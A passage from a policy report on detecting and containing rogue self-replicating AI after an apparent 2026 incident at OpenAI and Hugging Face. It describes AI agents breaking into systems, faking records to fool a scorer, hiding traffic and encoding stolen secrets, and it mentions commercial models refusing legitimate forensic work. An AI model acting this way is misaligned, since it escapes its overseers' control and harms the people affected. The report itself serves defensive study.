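The victims' own monitoring had mixed results. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and pick out related ones. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several other layers of Hugging Face's security raised signals during the attack, but nobody gave them high enough priority or put them together. The busiest day, with 44% of all recorded actions, was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder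 within minutes on any day of the week. Even so, Hugging Face, a specialist AI company with a security team, did better than the two organisations that Anthropic reached, neither of which had noticed its intruder.

According to noze, the agents also hid their traffic by sending commands through well-known public services, including datasets on Hugging Face's own site, so a filter that blocks suspicious addresses would not have stopped it.

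The most promising signal was probably the agents' own reasoning. Models of this type write out their thinking before they act, and another model can read it and raise an alarm. OpenAI did not monitor this reasoning in most of its research work at the time. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, and more than nine days before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight, but the claim is believable because the transcripts quoted by Wijk and colleagues show agents discussing quite openly how to fake their records to trick the scorer. However, this kind of monitoring would not cover an escaped copy.

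### Would the response have been fast enough?

Since copies die out only if their mean life is below 1.44 times the doubling time, a response that takes L hours can contain only an AI whose doubling time is longer than 0.69 × L. If these responses had been typical of how long each rogue copy survived, they would have contained AIs that doubled no faster than this:

| Response | From start to stop | Shortest doubling time it could contain |
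|---|---|---|
| PyPI removes the package | 1 hour | 42 minutes |
| Hugging Face cuts off the agents | 58 hours | 40 hours |
| OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 11.7 days | 8.1 days |
| Anthropic finds the earliest incident | At least 85 days | 59 days |

PyPI's automatic system would have been just fast enough against an AI that doubled every 50 minutes, the time a hop took in Palisade's laboratory. Hugging Face's response would have been fast enough against the paying copy that doubles every three days, but far too slow against Palisade's AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses would have been too slow against either.

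The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defenders, because the first detection in an outbreak is usually the slowest, when nobody yet knows what to look for. If the paying copy had gone unnoticed for as long as OpenAI's agents did, there would have been about 15 copies when the response began. Investigators could handle that many if they found a clue that all the copies shared, such as a payment method. With Anthropic's lag of 85 days, the formula gives more than 300 million copies. The copies would have run out of money or machines long before reaching that number, and somebody would surely have noticed sooner, but the outbreak would still have been far too large for one security team to handle.

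The comparison is too favourable in other respects. Removing the PyPI package prevented further downloads but did not clean the 15 systems that had already run it. Hugging Face and OpenAI were also each dealing with their own machines, with their own staff and full access to the logs, but those staff could not have entered a stranger's server room.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. An hour from sign to pause would meet even the 72-minute limit for Palisade's pace. In July the second step alone took five and a half hours. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert. This seems wise, because the people who received the June alert decided to do nothing.

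### Who may switch off somebody else's machine

Everyone who stopped something in these incidents owned or operated the system concerned. OpenAI ended its own tests, Hugging Face closed off its own network, and PyPI removed a package from its own registry, all without needing a judge. Stopping a rogue copy on a rented server would require the cloud company to act, and it can normally suspend a customer under its terms of service. The victim of an attack from that server can only complain, and the complaint may go unread.

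A government that wants to compel action generally has to rely on laws written for other purposes. In the United States, it usually asks a court for a warrant or an order against a hacker. In April 2021, the FBI got a court's permission to delete malicious programs from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners first. Hunting down rogue AI copies would require similar powers, but the FBI got this permission about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the underlying weaknesses. If rogue copies doubled every three days, they would double 14 times in six weeks, and each original copy would become about 16,000.

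Companies can also seek court orders, as Microsoft did in October 2020, when a US court allowed it to disable servers that controlled TrickBot, a large botnet. Within about a week, Microsoft said it and its partners had eliminated 94% of the botnet's critical infrastructure, including new servers the operators had added in response. TrickBot still survived for more than a year. Its human operators could rebuild it, and a rogue AI with a few surviving copies might also be able to rebuild itself.

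The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a more direct power to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. That would work well if the copies depended on the developer's servers, but it would do little about a copy on a stranger's computer.

If a rogue AI otherwise obeys the law, as one commenter imagined in the 2024 debate, the only grounds for a court to act may be a false identity used to open the account. Cloud companies have more freedom to act than governments, because a contract can forbid things that the law does not.

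### Keeping the evidence

Switching a machine off immediately can destroy evidence needed to find other affected machines, because a running program keeps keys and recent instructions in memory that is lost when the power goes off. Responders therefore prefer to disconnect the machine from the network and copy its memory and disk before wiping it. OpenAI preserved the storage when it took Artifactory offline on 5 July, and investigators later relied on stored records to reconstruct what the agents had done.

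US law lets investigators tell an online service to preserve a customer's existing records for 90 days, renewable once, without going to court first. They still need legal authority to read the contents. This suits rogue copies because preservation can begin before anyone has settled who is responsible.

Reading the evidence can also be slow. Hugging Face had over 17,000 recorded actions to go through, and much of the record was disguised. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that investigators found the rest once they had worked out how the agents encoded them. Hugging Face estimates that using AI cut the analysis from days to hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model,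 on its own machines. Anyone planning to hunt rogue AIs would benefit from arranging in advance for a model that will do this work.

The records may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes they found were small tests that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out more convincing ones. They spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing on the analysis. They had to delegate most of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found errors in its work and said they could not be sure that it had not misled them.

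The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Containment has to start before then, and for that investigators need to know only enough to recognise the next copy. They can work out later why the AI did it.

### Borders

Palisade's chain of copies crossed four countries in under three hours. Police cooperation between those countries is much slower. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to keep a 24-hour contact point and to preserve data quickly at another member's request, but India, one of the four, is not a member. Obtaining the data normally requires a formal request from one government to another. A White House review group found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer one.

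The European Union has made this process much faster for its members. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order a service provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Even the emergency deadline is three times as long as Palisade's whole chain took, and the rules cover only handing over and preserving data, not cutting off a customer's service.

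Informal contact between companies is quicker. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations within a day of discussing the stolen credentials, and no government had to be involved. A cloud company can also close an account because of a convincing email from another company's security team, wherever that team is. This works among firms that know and trust one another. The last few copies of a rogue AI are more likely to be running at a small hosting company that ignores complaints or relies on customers other companies refuse.

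### Reporting deadlines

Several laws require AI developers to tell the authorities about serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice that many of them have signed sets limits ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. The limit is five days for a serious security breach, including a model copying out its own weights.

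The next table shows how much a population could grow between discovery and the deadline if nobody acted. It uses doubling times of three days for the paying copy and an estimated ten hours for an AI that breaks into servers with a 6% success rate.

| Deadline | Growth if copies double every three days | Growth if copies double every ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (SB 53, danger to life) | 1.3 times | 5 times |
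| 2 days (EU code, critical infrastructure) | 1.6 times | 28 times |
| 72 hours (RAISE Act) | 2 times | About 150 times |
| 5 days (EU code, security breach) | 3.2 times | About 4,100 times |
| 15 days (SB 53, other incidents) | 32 times | More copies than there are computers to run them |

The shorter deadlines are adequate for an AI that has to earn money to rent computers, but they are all too long for one that spreads by hacking, because a useful warning would have to go out within hours. Developers can report earlier than required. OpenAI went public the day after it had made the connection with Hugging Face, well within every deadline in the table.

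But the deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI discovered its incident 12 days after agents regained access to the internet, and Anthropic discovered its own at least 12 weeks after the earliest break-in. Cutting a deadline from 15 days to three would have saved less time than better monitoring.

The definitions may be a bigger problem than the deadlines. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI that quietly copied itself to a hundred servers and hurt nobody might therefore not be reportable under the first definition, and lawyers could dispute whether it met the second. Yet a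 report would be most useful at that stage. The EU code fits this case much better because it expressly mentions models copying out their own weights.

The reports also go to public authorities, which can't do much with them unless they pass the details on to cloud companies, so that the companies know what to look for on their own machines. California's law, for example, sends reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't run data centres and whose long experience is with emergencies such as fires and earthquakes.

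### Last-resort options

If a rogue AI had spread around the world and ordinary measures had failed, governments might consider far more destructive ones. Michael Vermeer examined three for RAND, a US research organisation, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and releasing another AI to fight the first. He found none of them reliable, and all three could do enormous harm.

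Shutting down the internet would be difficult because nobody runs all of it. It consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and a network that withdraws its announcements becomes unreachable. A government can order networks in its own country to do this. Egypt's did so in January 2011 and kept most of the country offline for about five days. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated the cost at $90 million or more. A worldwide shutdown would need the cooperation of many governments and companies, which might disagree about whether there was an emergency.

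A general shutdown would also hurt the people trying to fix the problem. In October 2021 Facebook accidentally withdrew its own network's routing announcements and disappeared from the internet for about six hours, partly because its engineers had lost the remote access they needed to fix it. A general shutdown would interrupt hospitals, payments and food deliveries, and it would stop security updates from reaching machines that needed them. Copies of the AI that were already running would keep running without a connection, and dormant copies could become active later.

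A shutdown could stop new copies from spreading while it lasted. If copies double every three days, a two-day shutdown leaves about 37% fewer of them than there would otherwise have been. If they double every ten hours, it leaves 96% fewer. Growth resumes as soon as the connection does, unless people have used the two days to clean machines and fix the weakness. Cutting off only the worst-affected networks would do far less damage and might achieve most of the benefit, if somebody knew which networks those were.

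An electromagnetic pulse is a worse idea. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere produces a burst of radiation that can damage electronics and power lines across a very wide area. In 1962 a US test over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and later disabled several satellites. Nobody knows how many modern computers a pulse would destroy. Shielded data centres with their own generators might survive while water pumps, hospitals and the electricity grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

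Vermeer's remaining option is a specialised AI that hunts down rogue copies or occupies the computers they need. This avoids the physical destruction, but it means releasing a second self-spreading program, and defenders could lose control of that one too. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2003, when a worm called Welchia broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm named Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks Blaster had left working.

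## What compute surveillance costs in privacy, money and power

Compute surveillance would do far less damage than shutting down the internet, but people would have to put up with it every day, whether or not a rogue AI ever appeared. Nearly all the people being watched would be honest. In the earlier example of a cloud company with a million accounts, rogue copies held 100, so the company would also be checking the other 999,900.

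### What the records reveal about people and firms

Customer records alone can reveal sensitive information. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, said its members would have to collect names, payment details, home addresses, telephone numbers and a dated record of the network addresses each customer connected from. A network address usually gives a rough location, so a few years of these records would show roughly where somebody was whenever they logged in. Business customers would have to name anyone who owned at least a quarter of the company, information that many regard as a commercial secret.

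The coalition was especially worried about people under repressive governments. It feared that the rule would cover some of the services, such as virtual private networks, that they use to hide what they do online. A dissident who couldn't safely hand over a passport would then lose access even if nobody misused the records. Concern about the proposal extends beyond trade associations to the Global Network Initiative, whose members include human rights organisations (*GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*, 2024).

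Usage patterns usually reveal more about firms than about individuals. If a company keeps 5,000 accelerators busy for two months, anyone who sees the record can guess that it is training a large model, and a sudden stop may mean that the project has failed. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, says in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that foreign customers of IaaS (infrastructure as a service, or rented computing) don't want the US government to know how and why they use cloud services, partly because that information may be a trade secret. The usage pattern of a person who rents one accelerator might show little more than the hours they work.

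A rented machine can contain almost any kind of information, including patients' records, details of unreleased products and private messages. How much an inspector learns depends on what they are searching for. Scanning only for one company's stolen weights would reveal very little about an honest customer, but an inspector looking for agents that nobody controls would have to read instructions and conversations.

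### Checks that reveal less

ITIF expects cloud companies to check identity documents by hand, in many languages, because few customers have an electronic identity. Customers would send scans of their passports, which hackers would have a reason to steal. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that intruders might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside contractor.

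With an electronic identity, a customer's phone can prove that a government has verified the customer's identity without sending a copy of the document. EU law requires member countries to offer their residents, by the end of 2026, a digital wallet that can do this. But a proof that protects privacy may be less useful against replication. If the wallet gives each cloud company a different code for the same person, the companies can't tell when one stolen identity has opened accounts at ten of them. Using the same code everywhere would let them detect this, but it would also let them follow an honest customer from one company to the next.

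Usage patterns are easier to protect. A cloud company could run the detector itself and report only the flagged accounts, so no government agency would hold the full record. This requires no new technology, but the agency would have to trust the company to run the detector properly.

Protecting content is much harder. Goemans and colleagues suggest an automatic filter that keeps and inspects particular logs only when a very precise signal points to one kind of misuse. They think a cloud company could do this when it runs the model for its customers. When customers rent the hardware and run their own model, it might take advances in confidential computing, which processes data in sealed areas of a chip. Even then, they question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

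Another unsolved problem, listed by Baker and colleagues, is proving which program a chip ran when the user has deliberately disguised it. So for now, a government could do a lot to protect customer records and usage patterns, but monitoring content would mostly depend on trusting whoever reads it.

### The case against identity checks

ITIF mainly objects that the customers the government most wants to find will lie. They can use stolen cards and shell companies, or buy a verified account from another criminal. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, used valid accounts and stayed inside some American networks for at least five years. ITIF doubts that the proposed checks would have stopped it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition adds that the checks could increase demand for stolen identities, which would put honest people's accounts at greater risk.

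There are also legal objections. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally bars cloud companies from giving customer records to the government without consent, a warrant or another listed exception, and ITIF thinks the proposed reports fitted none of these. Companies would also have to check American customers to find out who was foreign, and the coalition doubted that the emergency law behind the proposal allowed the department to regulate dealings among Americans. Congress could fix both problems with a new law, but it could not remove the conflict ITIF expects with the European Union, whose highest court struck down an earlier data agreement over US government access to Europeans' data.

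The practical objection holds for skilled hackers but is weaker for a rogue AI that pays for its machines. Even if every copy got past the check by buying a verified account, the purchase would delay its replication. The copy in the earlier example saves about 33 cents an hour and needs $24 to start a successor. If a verified account cost $50, the copy would need $74, and saving that would take just over nine days instead of three. The limit on a copy's mean life would rise from 4.3 days to about 13.

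A check that fails to identify anyone can therefore still slow replication by making each new account harder to get. A copy could avoid this difficulty by sharing an account with other copies, although a shared account is easier to notice, or by breaking into its machines. The department had a different use of identity checks in mind, and neither ITIF nor the coalition considers this one.

### What the checks would cost

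The Commerce Department estimated that checking one customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called this far too low, citing a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each review. If an accelerator rents for a dollar an hour, $39 pays for about a day and a half of use, $500 for three weeks and $4,500 for six months. Even the lower bank figure is about ten times the price of renting an accelerator for a weekend.

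The bank figures are probably too high for most cloud customers. Fenergo, which ran the survey, sells compliance software to banks, and a bank may have to trace the owners of a complicated group of companies. Automatically comparing an identity document with a photo of the customer's face costs a dollar or two, and most individuals could pass that check in minutes. Investigating a sham company might take the slower, more expensive kind of check.

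Fixed costs would matter more to small companies. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme of identity checks. Spread over 1,000 new customers, $1 million is $1,000 per customer, but a company with a million new customers would pay $1 per customer. Identity checks could therefore help the largest cloud companies win business from smaller ones.

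Much of the coalition's complaint is that the rule might cover too many services. The coalition reads the department's definition as broad enough to include blogs and file storage. A rule limited to accelerators would avoid most of this problem. It would miss agents that rent access to a model instead of a machine, but the company that runs the model could check those customers.

### What banks have learned from watching money

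Banks have done something similar for decades under anti-money-laundering rules, which require them to identify customers, watch transactions and report suspicious ones. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, according to the Treasury's financial crime office.

In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, published 2017 figures from 19 banks. The banks spent about $2.4 billion on this work, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is about $3,750 per report, although the spending also paid for identity checks and other duties. At banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. If that share applied to all 19 banks, roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

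The rules seem to do even worse at recovering money. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, estimated in 2020 that authorities worldwide recovered about $3 billion a year out of some $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, or 0.1%, while businesses spent about $300 billion on compliance. On those figures, each recovered dollar cost $100. The estimate of criminal proceeds is very rough, because criminals hide their income, and the comparison leaves out the crimes that the rules deterred and the other uses of the reports. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that nearly three quarters of the staff it surveyed at six federal agencies had used such reports in investigations.

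The analogy with cloud computing is imperfect. ITIF points out that a bank can see what a transaction is, whereas a cloud company generally can't see what its customers are doing, so its reports would be less useful. Banks also hear little back from the government after filing reports, but security teams need a continuous exchange because a clue found at one company may be out of date by the time an agency has processed it.

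Partial success also helps less against replication. If police recover 10% of stolen money, the victims are better off by that amount. If investigators remove only 10% of a rogue AI's copies, the rest can replace them within hours or days. Identity checks, however, should be better at stopping an AI with no human accomplice than at stopping money launderers, who are usually real people with genuine passports.

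Recovered money is also a poor measure of the benefit, because the aim would be to prevent an outbreak. If surveillance cost $1 billion a year and an outbreak would cause $100 billion of damage, the surveillance would pay for itself by lowering the annual chance of an outbreak by one percentage point. Nobody has good evidence about how likely an outbreak is or how much surveillance would lower that chance. The banks' experience is a reason to be sceptical of judging a scheme's success by the number of reports it produces.

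### Customers who go elsewhere

ITIF expects some law-abiding foreign customers to leave American cloud companies if the checks become too intrusive. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warns that these customers might choose companies that are more vulnerable to hackers or pressure from a foreign government. A rogue AI would have an even stronger reason to leave, and nothing would keep it with its old supplier.

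Suppose customers can rent a million accelerators worldwide, and strict rules close 80% of them to rogue copies. The copies could still use the other 200,000. Starting from one copy and doubling every three days, they would fill a million accelerators in about 60 days and 200,000 in about 53. The rules would cut the maximum population by 80%, but they would not delay the early growth.

Displacement could make the remaining copies easier to find. If 100 copies moved from a company with a million accounts to one with 10,000, one account in 100 would be rogue. The detector in the earlier example would still raise 90 true alarms, but only about ten false ones instead of 1,000. But a company that attracts customers by not asking questions is unlikely to run the detector. Governments could press the few companies that refuse, for example by telling chip makers not to supply them, but this would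 work slowly because the companies would keep the chips they already have.

Honest customers can't always move elsewhere, and companies may turn them away to avoid trouble. In 2013 the British bank Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts because of the risk of money laundering. One of them was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis relied on to receive money from relatives abroad. Barclays did not have to show that any of the firms had broken the law. A cloud company that faced large fines for serving the wrong customer might also stop serving students or small businesses in countries where documents are hard to verify.

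### Who controls the off switch

A record of who rents computing gives its holder more power if the holder can use it to cut customers off. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 proposal, notes that the Commerce Secretary could have imposed prohibitions or conditions on foreign customers and on whole jurisdictions. A government that used such a power against a rogue AI might later use it against a trade rival.

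*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a much stronger institution, an international body that would control most of the computing used for the most advanced AI and could halt dangerous work by restricting access to it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly everything people can.) To keep that body from becoming tyrannical, countries would have their own means of stopping AI work, from collective off switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. This protects against one body refusing to act, but it also gives more people the power to stop AI work.

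Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which could greatly reduce the risk of misuse. Suppose that five countries each hold a key and that each key has a 1% chance a year of being compromised. If any one key is enough to act, the yearly chance that somebody can misuse the system is 4.9%. If three keys are needed, it falls to about 0.001%. The system could also remain fairly fast. If each country has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, at least three will do so in 99% of cases, but all five in only 59%.

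These figures assume that the keys are independent. Three close allies might agree to misuse the system, and a single flaw in its software could expose every key. A rogue AI would have a strong reason to look for such a flaw, since exploiting one could let it shut down the defenders' machines or find out which accelerators nobody was watching. This is plausible, because in July OpenAI's agents read stored passwords belonging to the company's own monitoring tool.

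Hackers have already exploited official surveillance. In 2024 US authorities disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and copied information gathered for court-ordered wiretaps. A mistake could also do a lot of damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An off switch that reached most of the world's accelerators would need much better protection against error than that update had.

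Even the suspicion that a chip has a hidden off switch can make customers buy from other suppliers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches and that building them in would help hackers. This is a good argument against a secret switch that one company or government can use, but a much weaker one against a chip that only reports its location, because a hacker who stole that information still couldn't turn the chip off. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with tools that can both verify and enforce. It seems sensible to keep those functions separate and let the chip's owner or the cloud company do the switching off wherever they are willing.

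### How far could surveillance go?

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. His most extreme example is a weapon that almost anyone could build from ordinary materials. To prevent its use, a government might have to watch everybody all the time. Bostrom imagines a device worn around the neck that sends sound and video to software and, if something looks suspicious, to a human officer. He calculated that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world economic output.

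Bostrom leaves open whether governments should build this system, and he warns that it could help a despotic government crush its opponents. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the idea, its author accepts that Bostrom offers a reason for surveillance and not a final verdict. But Bostrom also argues that governments might have to prepare such a system in advance, because a new danger could leave them only days to respond. His critics have reason to worry about this step, since a system kept on standby for emergencies would be available to every later government, including a bad one.

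Compute surveillance is far narrower, since it would cover some millions of accelerators and not people's homes. How long it could stay narrow depends on how small a capable AI becomes. If a rogue AI could copy itself using gaming PCs and television boxes, a government that wanted to find every copy would have to monitor billions of ordinary devices. That would be much closer to Bostrom's scenario, because those devices hold much of people's private lives. A government could avoid this by accepting that it will miss some copies and relying on other defences to limit what those copies can do.

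In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that expanding surveillance could radicalise people and so increase the number who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after suffering under a totalitarian government. A novel is weak evidence for a general effect, although repression has produced violent opponents. Ćirković would also map out future technologies so governments can identify the dangerous ones before they arrive. For replication, that would mean testing which models can copy themselves, which is much less intrusive than watching their users.

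Another critique, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is less reassuring about rogue AI than about weapons that need a malicious user, because none of the developers in the 2026 incidents wanted their agents to attack anyone.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic about ordinary defences than any of these writers. He thinks well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop a badly behaved one, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act, and the defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better security, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The alternatives he considers include forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, and letting a friendly AGI defend the world even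 though people could no longer correct it. He doesn't think any of them is likely.

Byrnes is writing about AI far more capable than a small model on a rented accelerator, so his essay is not an argument for monitoring today's cloud customers that closely. His argument also depends heavily on how strong the first serious rogue AI is. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives reasons to expect early attempts from systems no stronger than humanity. An AI that expects its developer to replace it might gamble despite poor odds, and another might overestimate itself. People could learn from such failures if they noticed them and acted. This is far from guaranteed, since OpenAI received its first warnings two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

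### Resilience or a chokepoint

The main policy dispute is over whether to protect society by controlling a few essential resources or by making everything else harder to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt and Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, favours control as one part of a broader plan. It compares AI chips to uranium, which countries had to secure to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under "compute security", governments would reliably track high-end chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using chips that can report their location. They would also keep smugglers from supplying terrorists and small hostile states.

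In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reject the nuclear comparison. Enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, but the main AI techniques are widely known among developers, and openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat it. They would rather pay people to report security flaws, help hospitals and schools test their defences, and build early warning systems. These measures work whether an attack comes from a criminal, a foreign government or an AI.

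Kapoor and Narayanan also call a government measure "extraordinary" if it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, restricts people who are not responsible for that harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. Identity checks for every cloud customer clearly restrict innocent people and are at least partly precautionary. But the Commerce Department followed the normal process for US agencies by publishing its proposal and asking for comments. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest intervention, so they might not object much to a register of accelerators. Routine searches of customers' data would be much harder to reconcile with their argument.

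The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, rejects as nonsense some opponents' claim that compute controls are a step towards a global totalitarian surveillance state, because many other industries already operate under similar rules. He is right about the controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Tracking aircraft parts or dangerous chemicals does not make a government totalitarian, and a serial number on an accelerator reveals nothing about anyone's opinions. His argument wouldn't cover a system that read what customers wrote, and he does not claim that it would. He also accepts that limiting the spread of AI has big drawbacks, and thinks governments should prepare now so that, if they need limits, they can impose them with less harm to freedom and the economy.

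The two approaches mostly affect different copies. Fixing weaknesses stops only an AI that breaks into machines, while identity checks stop only one that pays to use them. They also act on different parts of the growth model. In the earlier example of a population that settles on 28% of the machines open to it, fixing half of those machines would halve the final number of copies, whereas better detection that cut their average life from six days to four would make the population slowly die out.

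The comparison with uranium works better for training a leading model, which takes thousands of chips, than for replication, which may take only one. But resilience depends on owners who have neglected their machines for years. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in it, which they blame on the number of agencies and lawmakers who must cooperate. Giving every hospital a competent security team can't be done by presidential order, as restricting a few companies can.

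### Three designs compared

A government could require cloud companies to look for rogue copies by checking identities alone, by also analysing usage patterns, or by doing both and inspecting content.

| Design | What it could find | What it would miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Copies with no convincing identity, and sham companies with weak paperwork | Copies with a stolen identity, a hijacked account or a human accomplice | Dollars to thousands of dollars per customer, stores of sensitive documents, and honest people who can't prove who they are |
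| Identity and usage patterns | Fast growth in one account, and accounts whose activity doesn't fit the customer's stated business | Single copies that behave like an ordinary chatbot | False alarms, and the exposure of firms' business activity |
| Identity, usage patterns and content | Stolen weights, and agents whose instructions show that nobody controls them | Altered weights, and work hidden in sealed areas of a chip | Loss of confidentiality, heavy computing and legal costs, and the greatest scope for abuse |

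Adding usage patterns costs little, because cloud companies already collect much of the data for billing. Clearing the 1,090 alarms in the earlier example would cost $109,000 if each took an hour of work at $100 an hour. Checking a million customers at the Commerce Department's price would cost $39 million. But if the detector ran every week and its mistakes fell on customers at random each time, it would wrongly flag about 5% of honest customers in a year, or 50,000 people.

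Inspecting the content of customers' activity adds the most information, but does the most harm if a company inspects everybody's content. Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising in combination. In their example, a warning about dangerous content together with a jump in computing use could justify inspecting particular logs, unless the activity matched a verified customer's known business. In the example of a million accounts, a usage detector followed by an identity check left 81 rogue accounts and about ten honest ones under suspicion. If investigators opened only those, they would read the data of about ten honest customers per round instead of 999,900.

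A staged system like this seems clearly better than inspecting everything, and its worst intrusion would come last, when a judge could still refuse it. However, it would be slower. A warrant that took two days would be acceptable if the copies doubled every three days, but not if they doubled every hour. For fast-spreading copies, a cloud company could disconnect the flagged machine from the network at once and leave its contents unread until a judge had decided. An honest customer would lose some working time but no privacy, and the company could compensate them.
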